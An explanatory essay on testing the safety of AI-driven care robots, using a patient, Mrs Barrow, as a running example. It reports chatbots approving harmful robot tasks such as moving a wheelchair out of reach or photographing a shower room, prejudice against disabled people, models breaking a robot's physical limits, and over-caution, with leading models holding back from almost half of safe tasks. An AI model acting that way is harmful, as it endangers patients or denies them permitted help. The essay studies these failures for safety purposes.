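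Some robots, such as those in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), pair a model that reasons about the task with one that outputs movements. Google's safety layers include reasoning about safety before acting and separate low-level systems for functions such as avoiding collisions. A nurse could read the reasoning model's plan to "raise the patient slowly", but the movement model would determine the arm's actual speed.

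### Robot models in late 2026

Google's newest robot model dates from 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. This compares it only with Google's earlier models, not with rivals such as NVIDIA's GR00T series.

Neither company's model appears to be on sale for lifting, washing or feeding patients, or to have gone through a clinical trial of those tasks. The clearest medical example is SRT-H, a surgical system. *Six Safety Gates for the Next AI-Powered Healthcare Robots* (Nandi, 2026) reports that it did the clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal by itself, on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Even if it succeeded on all eight, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 31%.

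The Next Web's July 2026 article *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described such machines as still far from ready for the home. Companies are sending humanoids into homes anyway, so tests of how their models assess danger already matter.

### Would a model take away a wheelchair?

Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots available in December 2023: Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Llama 2. They told each one that it controlled a robot with arms and accurate vision, then gave it a list of tasks. Thirty-one were harmful, such as blackmail, theft and removing people's mobility aids, and others were ordinary chores like making coffee. They asked each chatbot to rate how feasible each task was and, in one version of the test, to say whether it was acceptable.

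HuggingChat accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach, which would prevent Mrs Barrow, who uses a wheelchair, from leaving the room.

The researchers argue that a safe robot would ask before moving the wheelchair, because the prompt contained nothing about whether the owner agreed or objected. Carers do sometimes move a wheelchair out of the way, but asking seems right for a care robot, because it takes a few seconds and the person may be unable to fetch the chair back.

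The wording of a task also affected the answers. All four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A robot that helps people wash will often have a camera in the bathroom, and anyone giving it a harmful instruction is unlikely to name the harm. Asking the chatbots to judge whether a task was acceptable reduced wrong decisions from about a fifth of all tasks to about an eighth.

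The researchers also found prejudice against disabled people. When they asked GPT-3.5 how far it would trust various people to collaborate, it gave low ratings to those described as blind, mute or paralysed. It also predicted that an autistic person would want the robot to stay far away. A care robot that acted on such judgements might discount a refusal from someone like Henry Evans, who cannot speak, or stay too far from an autistic person to help.

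Azeem and colleagues judge a model unsafe for general use on robots if it fails on even one prompt, much as engineers would ground an aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to stop using a model, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would do harm. They ran each version of the test only once per model, and the models are now three years old.

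### The ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first benchmark and "constitutions", safety rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of a model's instructions. Automatically rewriting one constitution raised a model's agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%.

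*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the next version, ASIMOV-2.0, with test cases based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. The researchers wrote 319 scenarios as text and used a video generator to make 287 short clips in which a safe situation becomes dangerous. At least five people answered the safety questions for each scenario or clip, and the researchers dropped cases where the answers differed too much.

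On text, the best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury. They did worse on questions about a robot's actions, and the top score for judging how an action would affect the risk was 74%. GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate.

The researchers also asked for the last moment when a humanoid could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, long enough for an arm moving at 10 cm per second to travel 7.5 cm.

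A further 164 images tested whether models follow a particular robot's stated physical limits. One robot may lift up to 10 kg with one arm, needs two arms for 10 to 20 kg, and must not lift anything heavier. Given a picture, the model has to point to the objects that the robot can safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

This result suggests that adding "never pull on her left arm" to the robot's instructions would not reliably protect Mrs Barrow. The images were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in her bedroom could be much lower. But a written instruction that a model sometimes fails to follow is not a safety function, so the maker would still need a physical limit on how hard the robot can pull.

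Giving models more time to reason improved their results, as did training them to reason explicitly about a robot's limits. A robot can easily take extra time to reason before lifting someone, but doing so is much less useful once the person has begun to slip. Jindal and colleagues also found that the smaller, faster models suited to a robot's own computer generally scored lower.

All three companies have since replaced the models in that test. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) released ASIMOV-Agentic alongside its Gemini Robotics 2 models. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls involving the movement model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. In its model card for the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions and monitoring people.

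The new model is better at detecting when someone is close, and The Next Web reports that it halts the robot until the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this kind of stop is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The stop is also no use during physical care, because someone is always close to the robot.

### Choosing the right response

A robot that recognises a hazard must also decide what to do about it. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of images, in settings that include homes, workplaces and clinics. For each task the model must choose one of six responses: go ahead, refuse, ask a question, go ahead with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a person. The last two apply only to sequences.

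The request "Help me sit up" could call for several of these responses. The robot might ask whether Mrs Barrow wants to sit against the pillows or on the edge of the bed. It might go ahead only after freeing her weak arm. If she turned pale halfway up, it should lower her and call the nurse.

A response counts as complete only if the model chooses the right type, identifies the danger, and proposes a suitable next step with any question or precautions the case needs. Another language model, GPT-5, marks the responses. It agreed with human markers on about 93% of a sample.

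| Model | Complete, single image | Complete, sequence | Went ahead when it should not have, single image | Held back from a safe task, single image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% | 47.0% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 7B, built for robots | 19.6% | 9.6% | 51.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 64.7% | 1.9% |
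| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% | 17.4% |

Leading models now approve almost no openly harmful requests. In tests with single images, Claude Opus 5.5 approved none and GPT-6 Astra approved 0.4%. This suggests that the 2023 results of Azeem and colleagues are out of date for the best models. However, the tasks differ from theirs, so the newer results do not show that today's models would refuse to take away the wheelchair.

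Handling a legitimate task well is harder. In sequences where GPT-6 Astra correctly decided to go ahead with precautions and identified the danger, its proposed handling still failed 27.1% of the time. The marking is also lenient for care work, since an answer passes the precautions check if it includes at least half of the precautions in the reference answer. If sitting Mrs Barrow up requires supporting her head, freeing her weak arm, moving slowly and watching for dizziness, an answer that left her arm trapped could still pass.

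Unclear reference answers explain only a little of the shortfall. When three other experts labelled a sample without seeing the reference answers, their majority choice of response type matched the reference in over 90% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 matched it in about 72%.

Too much caution also causes problems. Claude Opus 5.5 restricted or held back from almost half of the safe single-image tasks. Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples of safety decisions. After training, the models made complete decisions more often on both kinds of task, but they also called a person too early in more of the sequences where the robot could have recovered by itself. An early call would be a nuisance with a nurse nearby, but at night in an understaffed care home it could leave Mrs Barrow lying in an awkward position until someone came.

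None of these percentages can be turned into an injury rate, because the researchers chose hard and varied cases, while most of Mrs Barrow's mornings are similar.

### A right answer and a safe movement

EmbodiSafety and ASIMOV-2.0 test how models answer questions, without any robot touching a person. When a model correctly writes "support her weak shoulder" about Mrs Barrow, the benchmark would record a success even if the controller carrying this out bruised her by pressing too hard or holding her two centimetres too low.

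A feeding arm with weak motors and a fork that snaps under load may be quite safe near a face even if it can't explain why forks are dangerous. Good judgement helps most with hazards that depend on the situation, such as sitting someone up straight after hip surgery, and least with pressure and shear, which a camera can't measure and text seldom quantifies.

Tests that simulate movement get closer to the problem, but *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, points out that resetting a simulation after a failed attempt does not demonstrate physical recovery. A simulator can put a fallen patient back in bed instantly, but getting a real patient off the floor may be the most dangerous lift of the day.

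### Too few examples of touching people

Vision-language-action models have learned to clean kitchens and fold laundry from large sets of recorded robot movements. Few of those recordings include people, let alone people who need physical help. Wu and colleagues write that collecting robot datasets as large as those used to train other foundation models would take millions of robot-hours. Mrs Barrow's transfers take about 122 hours a year, so recording one million hours of lifting would require a year of transfers from roughly 8,200 people with her routine.

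A few datasets record how human carers help with daily activities, but according to Wu and colleagues, none captures the full complexity of physical contact between a person and a robot. For example, a video of a nurse sitting someone up shows where the nurse's hands go but not how hard they press. A robot's hands also have a different shape from the nurse's.

Simulation can multiply a small amount of human data, as Ban and colleagues did with recordings of six people. But their data still did not show how a frightened woman with one weak side behaves.

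Cui and colleagues used generated video for examples of rare accidents because robot recordings contain few dangerous events and staging them would be unsafe or impractical. A model can learn from such video what a trapped arm looks like, but not how much force the arm can bear, because the video generator has no measurements of skin.

E²-CARE needs no new training data for each home because it reuses a small set of skills and changes only the rules around them. Training those skills still requires data. Sensors between a nurse's hands and a patient's skin could provide training data that includes real force measurements, and could also help to set force limits.

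### Assurance when the tasks are open-ended

Hazard analysts usually start from a step-by-step plan of the task. A planner that can choose any of 20 skills at each of five steps can produce 3.2 million different plans, and trying each for five minutes would take about 30 years. With a vision-language-action model, there may be no list of steps to analyse.

The analysts can still check for protection against each kind of harmful contact, since a robot can crush, drag, twist or drop someone whatever the task. They can also analyse every skill separately, but skills that are safe separately may be harmful in combination. Raising the head of the bed is safe by itself, and so is resting an arm under Mrs Barrow's hips, but together they may drag her skin as she slides down the mattress.

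A certificate covers a stated use, and "whatever the user asks" is too vague to test. *ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient for governing robots, because it tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind warns customers that it has not tested its models on every make of robot. Azeem and colleagues suggest validating a robot for specific operating conditions if nobody can show that it is safe in general. Mrs Barrow's robot might then have approval to sit her up in one type of bed, with other tasks that involve touching her switched off.

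Version control works as well as before if the record includes everything that can change the robot's behaviour. For a planner, that means the language model, its instructions, the list of skills and any stored memory. If the language model runs on another company's servers, its behaviour could change without anyone modifying the robot, so change control rules would have to cover that supplier. The log should also keep each plan, because a language model may answer the same request differently at different times.

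Force limits carry over best to robots run by foundation models, because a sensor can enforce them regardless of why the robot is pushing. But different tasks need very different limits. Holding up all of Mrs Barrow's weight takes about 600 N, whereas the feeding arm that Nanavati and colleagues tested stopped at 1 N near the face. A robot that does both jobs has to switch between limits. If the foundation model controls the switch, it could misidentify the task and allow a lifting force near her mouth. Keeping the low limit by default would be safer, with a carer using a physical control to unlock the higher limit only for the parts of the arm that support her.

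Consent becomes harder to obtain because a request like "help me sit up" doesn't specify what the robot will touch. A patient may expect a hand behind her back, while the robot plans to pull off her blanket and take hold of her legs. A planner can read out each step and wait for the patient to agree, but a vision-language-action model may have no steps to read out. If a separate reasoning model describes the plan, somebody has to check that the robot's movements match the description.

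### Guardrails and gates

Several recent proposals would put separate checks around the foundation model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of safety that such checks should cover. Action safety concerns physical limits, such as the force on Mrs Barrow's back. Decision safety concerns whether the action suits the situation, such as whether she should sit up just after surgery. Human-centred safety concerns what people intend and expect, including whether she still wants to get up.

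Engineers can build a good force check with existing sensors. Checking the other two requires judgement, so the guardrail would probably contain a learned model too, and that model might miss the same problems as the planner.

Nandi reports on a paper in *npj Health Systems*, *Foundation model-enabled healthcare robots*, which proposes a framework of six safety gates, with checks throughout a robot's life. The researchers want developers to build safeguards in from the start. They consider encryption, authentication, access controls and activity logs mandatory, and recommend assurance that continues while the robot is running. They also recommend that testers try to mislead the robot's model, because people may deliberately manipulate it.

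They want filters to check the meaning of every type of input that the robot receives. A filter that only looked for dangerous words might block "kill the lights" and allow "pull her up by the left arm". To block the second instruction, the filter would also need an up-to-date care record showing which of Mrs Barrow's arms is weak.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that a robot should first demonstrate competence, and that its permission to act should then depend on whether people can recover from its credible failures. Their criteria are whether someone would detect the failure, whether the action can be interrupted, whether its effects can be reversed or treated, and whether the possible harm is limited. They would restrict, redesign or refuse to authorise an action that does not meet these criteria.

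"Help me sit up" can mean three different actions, and the criteria give a different answer for each.

| Action | Detect | Interrupt | Reverse or treat | Limit on harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the motorised head of the bed to 45 degrees, rails up | Yes, if the robot first checks that her arms are clear | Yes | Yes, lower the bed | Probably bruising or a skin tear | Allow, with the angle and speed restricted |
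| Lift her shoulders with the robot's arm | Not if her numb arm is trapped under a blanket | Yes, lower her to the mattress | A skin tear heals slowly; a shoulder injury may last | Only with a reliable force limit | Redesign, with touch sensors along the arm |
| Turn her to sit on the edge of the bed | A slide may be too quick to catch | Only while she is still over the mattress | A broken hip may never fully heal | No, because she could fall | Refuse unless a carer stands in front of her |

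These decisions are useful because they differ for actions that a language model might treat as equivalent. They also show why, as Liu and Liu argue, people must be where their intervention can affect the outcome. A remote operator could stop the bed from rising too far, but only someone within reach could catch Mrs Barrow at the edge of the mattress.

People using the framework still have to search for hazards. They must think of the trapped arm before they can ask whether anyone would detect it, and a robot that sits her up in a new way may create a failure that nobody considered. The criteria also need numerical limits, such as the maximum time a carer can take to notice a trapped arm. Liu and Liu say that the framework still needs empirical validation.

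Authorising actions one at a time also gives up much of a foundation model's appeal, because the robot could understand almost any request but carry out only those on an approved list. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, predicts something similar in the near term, with robots performing validated parts of larger procedures under a clinician's supervision. This may not be a great loss for Mrs Barrow. The robot could still understand her when she asked in her own words for help sitting up, raise the head of the bed, and call the nurse if she wanted to go further.
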